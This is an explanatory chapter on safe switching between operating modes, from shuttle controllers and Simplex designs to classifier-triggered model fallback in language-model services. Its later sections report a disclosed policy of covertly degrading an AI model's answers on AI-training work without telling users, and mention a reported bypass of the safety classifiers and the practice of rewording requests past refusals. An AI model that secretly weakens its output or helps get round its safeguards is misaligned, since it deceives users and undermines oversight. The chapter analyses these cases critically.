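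## Making the changeover safe and returning afterwards

Switching between two modes can be dangerous even when both are safe, because of either the vehicle's speed and position at the switch or the unfinished work its computer carries into the new mode.

### Two stable modes that are unstable together

Control engineers have a standard example of this. Two numbers, x and y, measure how far a machine is from its target, and each of two controllers brings both numbers to zero. In mode A they change according to

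dx/dt = −0.25x + y and dy/dt = −4x − 0.25y,

and in mode B according to

dx/dt = −0.25x + 4y and dy/dt = −x − 0.25y.

In both modes, the point (x, y) spirals into the centre of the graph. The spiral is twice as tall as it is wide in mode A, and twice as wide as it is tall in mode B. In either mode, a quarter turn takes about 0.79 seconds and shrinks the spiral by 18%.

Suppose the machine starts in mode A at x = 1 and y = 0. A quarter turn later it is at the far end of the tall spiral, at a distance of 2 × 0.82 = 1.64. If it switches to mode B there, the next quarter turn takes it along the wide spiral to a distance of 2.7. If it keeps switching every quarter turn, then after four quarter turns, or about 3.1 seconds, it is 7.3 times as far from its target as at the start, even though either controller alone would have brought it back.

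### How long to stay in a mode

The time a system stays in one mode before switching again is its dwell time. To find out how long is long enough, the designer gives each mode a measure of the remaining error that falls steadily while that mode runs. For mode A, 4x² + y² works, and for mode B, x² + 4y². Two numbers then matter:

- λ is the rate of decay. While a mode runs, its measure falls at least as fast as e^(−λt). In the example λ is 0.5 per second.
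- μ is the largest factor by which the measure can jump at a switch, when the new mode's measure replaces the old one. At x = 0 and y = 1, mode A's measure is 1 and mode B's is 4, so μ is 4.

After N switches in T seconds, the measure is at most μᴺ × e^(−λT) times its starting value. If the switches are τ seconds apart on average, N is about T/τ, and the bound becomes e^((ln μ/τ − λ)T). This shrinks to zero if

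τ > ln μ / λ.

For μ = 4 and λ = 0.5, τ must exceed 1.386/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds. João Hespanha and Stephen Morse proved the version that uses the average time between switches in 1999. It lets a system make a few quick switches if it then stays in one mode for long enough.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some systems can safely switch faster. This one can switch only slightly faster, because switching every 2.36 seconds (three quarters of a turn) still increases the distance by 11% each time. If a designer can find a single measure that falls in both modes, μ is 1, ln μ is 0, and the system can switch safely at any rate.

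In a safety scheme, the dwell time mostly limits the return to the planner. A shuttle that is about to hit a forklift can't wait 2.8 seconds before braking, but it can wait before going back to the planner. Stability is also a weaker property than safety. A machine that starts 20 cm off target and spends a quarter turn in each mode reaches 54 cm off target, even if it later settles perfectly. For a learned planner, there may be no known measure that provably falls while the planner drives, in which case λ is unknown. Simplex's one-step test still keeps the shuttle in the recoverable region, whichever controller is active, but it doesn't stop the shuttle from weaving.

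### The changeover in order

A changeover has five steps. The table applies them to the yard shuttle as it goes from full speed to route following.

| Step | In the shuttle | What a missing step can cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop or finish current work | Abort the planner's calculation or let it finish | Half-written data |
| Reach a state the next mode accepts | Slow from 6 to 2 m/s, within 30 cm of the stored line | The route follower starts outside its accepted conditions |
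| Transfer or discard stored state | Pass on the steering angle, drop the planned path | A jerk at the wheel, or a path from a faulty planner |
| Start the new mode | Give the route follower the steering at the next cycle | Two controllers steering, or none |
| Confirm | Check its first command, then announce the new mode | Other parts act as if the old mode were active |

In scheduling research, systems often kill their less critical tasks when they change modes. Santy, Nelissen and Goossens (2013), in *Improving Mixed-Criticality System Consistency and Behavior on Multiprocessor Platforms*, object that a task may be changing shared data when the system kills it. They consider it safer to let the task finish, even after its deadline. That makes sense after an overload, but not after a fault in the planner, when its last result is unwanted. The designer can instead have the planner write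 to a private copy that other tasks see only once it is complete, so that killing the planner doesn't leave shared data partly changed.

The second step needs its own controller. Neither the planner nor the route follower can slow the shuttle from 6 to 2 m/s after a planner fault, but the controlled stop can, because the assessor accepted it from speeds up to 6 m/s. The switching logic can therefore begin a controlled stop and hand over to the route follower after 8 m, when the shuttle has slowed to 2 m/s. If the route follower isn't ready, or the shuttle is too far from the line because the planner was passing a pallet, the controlled stop continues and halts the shuttle within another metre. This keeps an accepted controller driving the shuttle throughout, although the handover at 2 m/s still needs evidence.

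Stored state is easy to overlook in a changeover. A route follower typically corrects a steady sideways drift by adding up past deviations and steering against the total. Suppose it adds half a degree of steering per second for each metre of deviation, and runs in the background while the planner drives 30 cm to one side of the route for a minute. It accumulates 9 degrees of steering and applies them all as soon as it takes over. Engineers can prevent this by setting the total so that the follower's first command matches the current steering angle, a technique called bumpless transfer. In a language-model service, the corresponding stored state is the text of the conversation.

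*Timing Assurance of Avionic Reconfiguration Schemes using Formal Analysis* (da Fontoura, do Nascimento and colleagues, 2019) describes a central manager that moves avionics applications off a failed computer. Every computer already stores the software it might have to run, because sending it during a failure would saturate the network. The manager signals which schedule each computer should adopt. A small program on each affected computer then requests a health report from its counterpart on the failed part, and the computer keeps its old schedule unless the report confirms the failure. Once the failure is confirmed, all the computers start the new schedule together at the next major cycle, the point where the fixed pattern of time slots repeats. If any step fails, the system discards the whole change.

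The local check prevents one faulty manager from disabling a healthy aircraft. It also takes time, and da Fontoura and colleagues require each application to tolerate being out of service until the change is complete. A shuttle at 6 m/s travels 60 cm in every extra tenth of a second, so it would be better to start braking and confirm the fault while slowing down.

### Assured reconfiguration

Strunk and Knight wanted to prove changeover sequences correct for every permitted change, rather than test a few. In *Assured Reconfiguration of Embedded Real-Time Software*, a system has a fixed set of specifications, each describing one level of function. During a reconfiguration, the system stops operating under one specification and starts operating under another.

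The designer states several conditions for each software module. The postcondition describes the minimum coherent state the module must be in whenever none of its functions is running. The precondition describes what the module needs before it can start at a given level of service, and the transition condition describes what must hold while it moves to that level. Each module also has time limits. Proofs about the whole system then follow from these smaller facts, which are easier to establish.

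Strunk and Knight (2004) illustrated the method with NASA's Runway Incursion Prevention System, which warns pilots of objects on the runway. Their version of its monitoring software has four levels: monitoring the runway and its surroundings, monitoring only the runway, halting and alerting the pilots, and commanding a climb and alerting the pilots.

Strunk and Knight (2005) extended that work from a single process to several applications running at once. They used fail-stop computers, which halt when they fail instead of producing wrong output, and which preserve part of their storage. A reconfiguration begins when an application signals a problem and ends when all applications have finished initialising or a second signal arrives. They require a suitable new configuration, a time bound and an invariant that holds throughout, as well as a restriction on the sequences of signals.

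Their example is an unmanned aircraft with four applications: sensors, flight control, autopilot and pilot interface. The system switches among eight configurations when the state of the electrical power, rudder or autopilot changes. It provides full service when it has alternator power and the rudder and autopilot both work. With a faulty autopilot, it may only hold altitude. On battery power, it switches the autopilot off and keeps only flight control. If the rudder sticks fully to one side, the flight controls compensate.

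If the rudder sticks during full service, the change takes four frames, which are fixed slices of time:

1. The sensor application signals the fault while the others run normally.
2. All the applications prepare for a possible reconfiguration by establishing their postconditions.
3. The flight control application prepares to compensate for the rudder, and the others run normally.
4. All the applications run normally in the new configuration.

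Since each stage has a time bound, the whole change has one too. Knight and Strunk proved the general result once, in the theorem prover PVS, and a designer can reuse the proof. PVS took more than three and a half hours on one part of it. When the designer describes a particular system, PVS generates the facts that remain to be proved about it. For the aircraft there were 75, most of them trivial or a product of how PVS works. Knight and Strunk proved them all, but expect that the proofs could be harder for larger systems.

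The method assumes that components are fail-stop, meaning that a faulty one halts instead of producing wrong output. This suits a shuttle's route follower better than its planner, because a neural network that misreads a scene keeps issuing confident commands. A monitor has to detect and block those commands for the assumption to hold, so the proof depends on the monitor catching them.

### Old and new tasks on one processor

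The old mode's tasks can still be running when the new mode's tasks arrive, and a mode-change protocol has to handle the resulting overload. *Design and analyses of functional mode changes for mixed-criticality systems* (Sundar, Ramanathan and Easwaran, 2023) treats this overload as a separate problem from a task exceeding its time budget. The protocol can wait until the processor is idle before starting any new task, or it can delay each new task by a fixed amount, called its offset.

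This example uses invented figures for one of the shuttle's processors. Higher rows have higher priority.

| Task | Runs in | Time needed | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision check | Both modes | 10 ms | 50 ms |
| Route follower | New mode | 30 ms | 100 ms |
| Planner | Old mode | 40 ms, due after 80 ms | 100 ms |
| Map builder | Old mode | 60 ms | 300 ms |

The old mode uses 80% of the processor and the new mode 50%, but all four tasks together need 110%. Suppose the operator orders the switch to route following at the worst moment, just as every old task has begun a job. The old tasks may finish these jobs but may not start new ones.

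| Rule | Planner's last job ends | First route-following command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start the new task at once | 90 ms, too late | 40 ms |
| Delay the new task by 50 ms | 50 ms | 90 ms |
| Wait until the processor is idle | 50 ms | 170 ms |

Waiting for idle time is slow here because the route follower has to wait for the map builder, which has nothing to do with steering. But old and new jobs never compete, apart from those of tasks common to both modes, so the designer needs little extra analysis. An offset gives a faster change, but the designer has to calculate one for each new task in each permitted transition. Sundar and colleagues present an algorithm that calculates these offsets and keeps those of the most critical tasks as short as possible. They found, using artificial sets of tasks, that combining offsets with reduced service for some tasks was effective against overload,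 both within a mode and during a switch.

Some new tasks cannot wait, so de Niz and Phan, in *Partitioned Scheduling of Multi-Modal Mixed-Criticality Real-Time Systems on Multiprocessor Platforms*, start them immediately and hold back less critical work instead. In their example, a car's pedestrian detection is highly critical on a street and less so on a motorway, while suspension control is a comfort feature on a street but critical at speed. If an overload in street mode delays the suspension task and the car then enters the motorway, the delayed job becomes critical and may already be too late to meet its deadline.

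One scheduler calculates in advance, for each task and transition, the latest moment at which less critical jobs may still interrupt the task, and stops those jobs at that moment. In tests on artificial workloads, it tolerated nearly twice as much overload as a scheme that ignored modes, and reduced the number of processors needed by up to half. The comparison shows that planning for transitions helps, but not whether holding back old work is better than delaying new work.

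### A second failure, and systems that never settle

de Niz and Phan assume that requests to change mode are far enough apart not to interfere, which they describe as common in this field. Their transition lasts until every job from the old mode has finished or missed its deadline. In the shuttle example, that could take up to 300 milliseconds because of the map builder. da Fontoura and colleagues likewise assume that failures occur one at a time.

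Assuming that no second failure will occur during a changeover can be unsafe, because failures with a common cause tend to occur together. A sagging power supply, for example, can knock out the planner's processor and, a second later, the lidar. If failures were independent and occurred once per 1,000 hours on average, the chance of another during a two-second changeover would be about 1 in 1.8 million. The changeover also puts unusual demands on the system, such as hard braking and starting software that rarely runs.

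When a second failure occurs, the system can finish the first change and then begin another, abandon the change and go back, or go directly to the last-resort mode. Finishing is safe only if the intermediate mode can survive the new failure for long enough. Going back works during a return from the fallback, provided the fallback keeps running until the better mode has confirmed its start. It doesn't work if the old mode has failed. If the shuttle slows down using the controlled stop, going directly to the last-resort mode is easy because the shuttle is already braking and only has to continue.

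The designer also has to prevent endless sequences of changes. If each new signal restarts a reconfiguration, a steady stream of signals can keep a system from ever completing one, even though each attempt is within its time bound. Wilkinson (2009), in *Towards Certifiable Reconfigurable Real-time Mission Critical Software Systems*, describes a related problem called configuration thrashing, in which the system spends most or all of its resources on reconfiguring and has too little left for its real work. It may then miss deadlines, which can make certification impossible. If the shuttle takes 2 seconds to switch down and 2 seconds to switch back up, and gets only 6 seconds of steady driving in each cycle, it spends 40% of its time changing modes.

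Much of this checking can happen before the system is in use. Feiler and Li, in *Consistency in Dynamic Reconfiguration*, analyse Simplex-based systems offline to find inconsistent configurations and paths that lead back to consistent ones. Stoller, Jayasankar and Liu (2025), in *Resilience through Automated Adaptive Configuration for Distribution and Replication*, give an algorithm that generates the rules for responding to recoveries as well as failures. Both matter because a part that repeatedly fails and recovers can switch a system back and forth between two good configurations. A simple safeguard is to count the returns, so that after three in ten minutes, for example, the shuttle could stay in its fallback until a person has inspected it.

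### Whether to return at all

According to Phan and colleagues, the original Simplex design disables the advanced controller after an unrecoverable command, and only a person can enable it again. This prevents the system from cycling between controllers and means that somebody looks at the cause. However, the system has to wait for a person even if the cause was brief, such as a gust of wind. Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dynamic Simplex* that a system that stays in its fallback after the danger has passed may never complete its mission.

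An automatic return needs a stricter condition than the absence of the original trigger. Suppose the shuttle slows down whenever the planner takes longer than 70 ms, and in a busy yard the planner takes between 66 and 74 ms. With a single threshold, the shuttle could switch modes several times a second. If it returns only after the planner has stayed under 55 ms for 30 seconds, it slows down once and remains slow until the yard empties. Engineers call this gap between the entry and exit thresholds hysteresis. The 30-second requirement also sets a minimum dwell time in the slower mode.

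The exit threshold would be better based on the number of people and forklifts nearby than on the planner's calculation time, since that number doesn't depend on which mode is active. If the reduced-speed mode lightens the planner's work, the calculation time falls even though the yard is as crowded as before. The shuttle then speeds up and overloads the planner again.

### Neural Simplex

Neural Simplex, a design by Phan and colleagues, can return control to its neural network under either of two rules. The simpler rule requires extra distance from obstacles. They tried it on a simulated rover 20 cm across, with a top speed of 0.8 m/s and a braking rate of 1.6 m/s². At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would leave less than 41 cm to the nearest obstacle (20 cm to brake, 20 cm of safety distance and 1 cm for blind spots between the sensors). The network gets control back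 only when the nearest obstacle is at least 81 cm away. The extra 40 cm is the farthest the rover can travel in five 0.1-second steps, so the fallback cannot trigger again in the next four steps.

A rover that only braked would stay near the obstacle and never meet this condition. The fallback therefore stops, turns to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives on until the network can take over. A designer who gives the shuttle a similar return rule has to make sure that its fallback can reach a state from which return is possible.

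The other rule allows the return if a simulation of the network and the machine over a number of steps produces no new takeover. Phan and colleagues say that neither rule affects safety, because the ordinary test still checks every command after the return. This is true as long as that test and its physical model are correct.

While the fallback drives, the network runs in shadow mode, proposing commands that don't reach the motors. A simulation works out what each command would have done, and the training algorithm gives the network a large penalty for unrecoverable ones. The penalty proved essential in an experiment with a simulated pendulum. When Phan and colleagues instead replaced bad commands with the fallback's good ones and trained on those, the resulting networks issued unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs, apparently because training only on corrected commands didn't teach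 them what to avoid. Networks trained with penalties issued no unrecoverable commands.

In 10,000 runs of the rover through a field of 12 obstacles, the fallback took over in 456. It controlled the rover for 70,974 steps in total, or about 16 seconds per affected run, and the network received one training update in each of those steps. Phan and colleagues then tested several versions of the network without the fallback, each from the same 1,000 starting points.

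| Result of the run | Initial network | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates, which concentrated on the places where the network had gone wrong, helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training. However, the obstacles were in the same positions in training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning this particular obstacle layout.

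They also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a person with diabetes. The fallback switches the pump off, since nothing can remove insulin already delivered. They deliberately started with a poorly trained network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The failure-free testing formula, applied to those 9,600 runs, gives a takeover rate below about 1 in 2,100 runs at 99% confidence, for simulated patients like those in the test.

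### Dynamic Simplex

A distance margin doesn't account for the road ahead, so a car might return to its learned controller just before a roundabout or a rainstorm and have to leave it again at once. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the return as a planning problem. When the car's situation changes, their software simulates 500 possible futures, with different weather, traffic and camera failures, and chooses the controller that scores best on average over the next three stretches of road. The score rewards speed, penalises likely collisions, and deducts more for each additional switch. The deduction for switching applies only to the decision to return, so a car that has already switched often is no slower to leave the learned controller when it becomes dangerous.

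They also bar returns at junctions, during lane changes and on roundabouts. The decision to return can take this much computing because, as they point out, delaying it doesn't endanger anyone. Before switching to the fallback, the car slows down if it is going too fast for that mode.

The scheme was tested in the driving simulator CARLA, with a learned controller that steered by camera and the simulator's autopilot as the fallback. The table covers 30 runs per track, all without injected sensor faults. In the greedy version, the car returns to the learned controller as soon as that controller scores better for the next step.

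| Track | One-way Simplex | Greedy return | Dynamic Simplex | Returns per run, greedy and dynamic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 251 s, all finished | 129 s, 2 failed | 152 s, 1 failed | 4.5 and 2.4 |
| 2 | All 30 failed | 108 s, all finished | 111 s, all finished | 1.5 and 0.7 |
| 3 | 565 s, 1 failed | 427 s, 1 failed | 362 s, all finished | 4.7 and 3.0 |
| 4 | 146 s, all finished | 117 s, all finished | 106 s, all finished | 2.4 and 1.5 |

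The times are medians. Planning ahead roughly halved the number of returns on two tracks and added little time. Its advantage was clearer when the central camera became covered partway through the drive and stayed covered. In that test, the greedy version failed to finish 33 of 120 runs, and Dynamic Simplex failed to finish 6.

The track 2 results show how much the fallback matters. The autopilot never finished that track on its own, so a car that switched to it permanently was bound to fail. Luo and colleagues did not verify the autopilot, although it is called a "safety controller". The decision to leave the learned controller also came from a neural network, trained on 164 hours of simulated driving. They say a designer could add a proven switching condition. Without one, the experiments support the return rule but do not guarantee safety.

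### Returning when the processor is idle

Returning to normal mode after an overload can be much simpler. A common rule in mixed-criticality scheduling is to restore the dropped tasks as soon as the processor has no work left. No unfinished job can then delay later ones, so the system behaves as if it were starting fresh in normal mode, a case the designer has already analysed.

In the earlier scheduling example, the collision check overran, the system dropped the plan refinement at 10 ms, and the check finished at 17 ms. The processor was then idle, so normal mode could resume 7 ms after the switch, in time for the next refinement at 20 ms. If the check overran every time, the system would switch down and back every 20 ms and lose half of the refinements. Switching this rapidly would be alarming in a vehicle's steering, but it doesn't harm the schedule because nothing carries over from one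 cycle to the next. Someone still has to show that the shuttle can drive with half the refinements missing.

Several processors may rarely all be idle at once. If each of four is idle 35% of the time, independently of the others, all four are idle together only 1.5% of the time. Santy and colleagues therefore looked for a way to re-enable tasks on such computers as the load falls. They note that most earlier work had assumed the less critical tasks would never resume.

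An idle processor doesn't show that a fault is gone. If a task is stuck in a loop, the processor never becomes idle, and the system correctly stays in degraded mode. But a planner whose network has corrupted weights may finish every calculation on time and still produce bad paths, so the system also needs evidence that the paths are good before it leaves degraded mode.

### Retraining reopens the certificate

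When Neural Simplex returns control to the network, the network is no longer the one an assessor examined. One reason to accept this is that the monitor and fallback are unchanged. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a similar goal for ASTM F3269, a standard for monitoring complex functions in drones. The goal was for the US aviation authority to accept monitors built to the standard as sufficient, so that the functions they guard could change without recertifying the whole vehicle.

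An unchanged monitor can still prevent collisions, but retraining may worsen behaviour that the monitor doesn't check. After 20,000 updates, the rover's network reached the target slightly more often and issued fewer unrecoverable commands, but it ran out of time in 49 runs instead of 35. An assessor who had accepted the mode partly because it seldom ran out of time would have to reassess it.

Each retraining also casts doubt on whether the test hours gathered so far still apply. If the return rule simulates the network to predict the next takeover, retraining also changes the switching logic.

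A designer can keep most of the benefit by separating learning from driving. With the planner in shadow mode, the shuttle records what the planner would have done. Engineers retrain a copy offline, and the copy goes through testing and approval as an update. Until the update is approved, the shuttle returns to the old planner, which may make the same mistake in the same place. The fallback has to catch it each time and some journeys are lost, but the shuttle still uses only the modes the assessor accepted.

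## Switching between language models in a live service

The shuttle uses only modes that an assessor accepted. Language-model services have no such assessor, but some now switch models in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a detailed description of how it does this. Each model, with its settings and safeguards, is a pre-evaluated mode.

The switch keeps the strongest model from answering requests where its help could be dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Claude Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check what the model reads and writes. When a classifier flags something, a less capable model usually answers instead. Anthropic relies on this fallback model because it can do less damage. Nobody can analyse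 it the way engineers analyse the shuttle's route follower, which they trust because of that analysis.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a security company's software asks Fable 5 to write a working exploit for a known bug. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, as it stood in November 2026, describes what happens if the developer has turned on automatic fallback:

1. A classifier declines the request and reports a policy category, here "cyber".
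2. Anthropic's servers look up the recommended fallback for that model and category, in this case Opus 4.8, and run the same request on it.
3. The developer receives one response, which names Opus 4.8 as the model that answered. A marker in it records which model declined and in which category.
4. For about an hour, later requests in that conversation go straight to Opus 4.8.

The hour works like a minimum dwell time. It saves the customer from paying on every turn for an attempt that Fable 5 would probably decline again. The drawback is that harmless follow-up questions also go to the weaker model. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the full hour, so the developer's program must handle an earlier return to Fable 5.

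Developers have to opt in to switching; otherwise they get the refusal. In Anthropic's own apps, switching is on by default. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user sees a notice, the answer is labeled with the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays on that model until the user changes it back. If the user has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or send it to the weaker model manually.

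The choice of fallback depends on both the model and the category. Anthropic's *Model configuration* lists these routes for Claude Code, its programming agent:

| Model that declined | Biology | Cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | None, so the refusal stands | Opus 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | None, so the refusal stands | Sonnet 5 |

Routing by category lets each request go to a model that is weaker in the relevant field, so a biologist doesn't have to drop back as far as a penetration tester. But this causes a problem when the session stays on the fallback model. A biologist's first flagged question moves the session from Fable 5 to Opus 5. Opus 5 has its own biology classifiers and no biology fallback, so later flagged questions are refused until the user switches back. A designer should therefore check sequences of mode changes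 as well as single changes, because steps that are each reasonable can together lead to a dead end.

### What the second model inherits

If the classifier triggers the switch before the first model has written anything, the handover is simple because the second model receives the original request. A switch partway through an answer is more complicated and depends on how the service delivers text. If the service sends text to the user as the model writes it, the second model continues from the partial text, and the user reads a single answer written by two models. If the service sends only finished answers, it leaves out the partial text and the second model starts again.

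On the next turn, the developer's program sends the conversation back, and Anthropic specifies which parts of the interrupted answer to include.

| Part written before the handover | Next turn |
| --- | --- |
| Text | Keep |
| Reasoning, the model's working notes | Drop |
| Tool call for the developer's program to run | Drop |
| Tool call for Anthropic's servers to run | Keep if its result is there, otherwise drop |

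Switching models can also discard reasoning from earlier turns. Only Fable 5.1 and its sister model Mythos 5.1 can read Fable 5.1's reasoning. Anthropic's servers drop any reasoning the new model can't read, and report the loss only to developers who turn on a special setting.

Someone chatting about recipes will hardly notice the loss of the first model's reasoning, but it can be serious for an agent, a model that carries out a long task by calling tools. For example, an agent might be moving customer records to a new database. It has copied them and noted in its reasoning that 200 records look damaged, so the old table must stay for now. Its visible text reads only "Copy finished." A classifier then flags a log file that mentions malware, and the second model takes over. The second model has the visible text and the results of earlier tool calls, but not the warning. Unless those results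 make the damage obvious, it may delete the old table.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web pages, so an agent can switch models because of material it opens when the user has typed nothing suspicious. In Claude Code, even the first request of a session can trigger the switch if the project folder contains security or biology material.

A dropped tool call can also cause an action to be repeated. If a program carries out each call as soon as it appears in the stream, it might send a payment just before the handover. When the call is then dropped from the conversation, the second model has no record of it and could send the payment again. Waiting for the complete response before acting avoids this but is somewhat slower.

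Text survives a switch between models, so a developer can have the agent regularly write down what it has done and what remains open. The developer can ask for a summary of actions taken, but asking for a running log of the model's reasoning can itself trigger a refusal, because Anthropic blocks attempts to copy its models' reasoning.

Agents also delegate work to subagents, which make their own model calls. When those calls start inside a tool, the developer has to configure fallback for them separately. If a Claude Code user has asked to approve every switch, a subagent that needs to switch models fails because it can't pause for approval, and the main agent has to handle the unfinished task.

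Some settings carry over between models, though this doesn't always help. Claude Code keeps the effort level, which controls how much a model reasons. A session on Opus 5.5 at its default, medium, continues on Opus 4.8 at medium, although the default for Opus 4.8 is high. Anthropic also notes that the same level name doesn't mean the same amount of reasoning in different models. The fallback therefore runs in a configuration the user never chose, and a developer who tested Opus 4.8 at its default tested a different one.

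### When the models are busy

Overloads, rate limits (caps on how much a customer may send) and server errors on Fable 5 do not trigger this fallback. The developer's program gets the error and must wait, retry or give up. The photo services described earlier switch to smaller networks under load to raise their effective accuracy, but here the customer chooses whether to switch. A company that tested its product on Fable 5 can therefore rely on the fact that load alone will never bring in a different model, but its users will sometimes get an error message when a slightly worse answer was available.

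If the fallback model is busy, the servers don't try it, and the refusal stands. Heavy traffic can't send a flagged request back to the model that declined it, so the scheme errs on the side of caution. Users whose flagged requests were legitimate get no answer.

Anthropic advises customers to set the fallback model's rate limits according to the number of refusals they expect. Those limits can be too low, because after a refusal the fallback also handles the later turns of the conversation. Suppose 100 conversations start every minute, each with ten requests, and in four of them a classifier flags the third request. That produces four refusals a minute, but the fallback has to answer requests three to ten in each of those conversations, or 32 requests a minute. The 4% is invented, but it is consistent with an early finding from Anthropic, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety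 fables* quotes, that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback.

Claude Code handles overload separately from safety fallbacks. A user can list up to three models for it to try when the primary model is overloaded or unavailable. That switch lasts for one turn, and the next message goes to the primary model again, but after a safety fallback the session stays on the fallback model. The difference makes sense because an overload passes by itself, while the flagged text remains in the conversation.

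### The dispute over hidden limits

When Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, it already fell back visibly on cybersecurity and biology requests, but not on requests about building frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to a passage in the system card, the safety report published with the model. The passage said that for work such as designing training infrastructure, Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would deliberately make it less effective without telling the user. The methods included altering the prompt, adjusting the network's internal signals and retraining a small part of its weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

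So no second model was involved. The service had a hidden mode of the same model, under the same name.

The policy angered researchers. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling", and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is a pretext for monopoly. Anthropic quickly apologised and announced that flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

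In the statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the limits. It argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. This argument has some merit, because an attacker who sees every refusal can keep rewording a request until it gets through. Anthropic now charges for refusals in some categories to make such attempts more expensive, and it warned that making the limits visible might bring more false positives.

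The case for visibility is still stronger. A rate of 0.03% means 300 weakened answers in a million, but an engineer who got poor advice about training a model could not tell whether it was one of the 300. Engineers would therefore have reason to doubt even the answers that Anthropic had not weakened. The customer's logs would also record every weakened answer as ordinary Fable 5 output, so any quality measurement based on them would mix two modes.

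### Widening and narrowing the trigger

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that most people who asked about a blood test would be switched to the weaker model unnecessarily. In August 2026, it retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

That figure covers all biology fallbacks, both needed and needless. If the new classifier still catches everything it should, at least 85% of the old fallbacks were needless. If it now misses some dangerous requests, part of the drop comes from requests that should still trigger a fallback. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or bad ends), but it gives no miss rate. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular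 design still go to Opus 5, so the primary model remains unsuitable for professional drug research.

The cybersecurity trigger had instead become more sensitive. Amazon researchers found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for all users until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

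A broad trigger is easier to justify here than on the shuttle, because a needless switch usually produces a weaker answer rather than a rear-end collision with a forklift. But a nurse who gets worse advice about a drug interaction may pass the mistake on to a patient. Both changes also updated the switching logic, so measurements of the old classifiers don't apply to the new ones.

### Servers that were supposed to be equivalent

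An operating mode depends on the hardware and server configuration as well as the model. Anthropic runs the same model on several kinds of chip and in several server configurations, and aims for equal quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the company fell short of this aim in August and September 2025.

On 5 August, some requests to the language model Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for very long inputs, which gave worse answers to ordinary requests. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread load across servers unintentionally sent more short requests to the long-input servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. Some had far more, because a conversation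 that reached a wrong server tended to stay there.

Two other faults overlapped with this one. A misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler bug sometimes made a model discard its most probable next word. The complaints looked random because the three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy tests and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Suppose the right server answers 80% of test questions correctly and the wrong one 70%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average falls by 0.08 percentage points, and with 16% misrouted, as in the worst hour, it falls by 1.6. A test of 500 questions has a sampling error of about 1.8 points, so it could not reliably detect either drop. Testing each server configuration separately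 would show the full ten-point gap. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

The postmortem also contains a promise: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." If the promise covers only deliberate decisions, the incident didn't break it. But a change meant only to balance load made answers worse for a large group of users, so load can lower quality without anyone intending it. Labeling answers with the model's name would not have revealed the problem, because every misrouted answer did come from Sonnet 4.

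### Substitution at a usage limit

Some services also switch models when a customer has used up an allowance. According to OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.5, subscribers on two ChatGPT plans could send 160 messages every three hours, after which their chats moved to a smaller "mini" version until the limit reset. Free users' limits could vary with system conditions. According to another OpenAI page, administrators on business plans could also have a mini model handle requests that ChatGPT had automatically chosen for deeper reasoning.

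OpenAI has since withdrawn some of these rules. Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send* reports that free accounts and Go, the cheaper of the two plans, no longer have limits on text-only prompts. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Plus and Pro subscribers would no longer move to a mini model when they reached their voice limit.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* says that subscribers who use up an included Fable allowance can either buy credits to continue or pick another model. Automatic substitution keeps a conversation going, which suits casual use. A forced choice is safer for someone halfway through checking a contract, because the smaller model needs its own evidence, just as a compressed model does, and the user may not notice an automatic switch.

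### How far the three claims hold

Most of the evidence that each mode is safe comes from the developer. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, also tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but that evaluation doesn't make the modes pre-certified. Falling back to a weaker model prevents more harm when the stronger model can do something the weaker one can't. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report, it found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5, so falling back prevents little harm for tasks like that.

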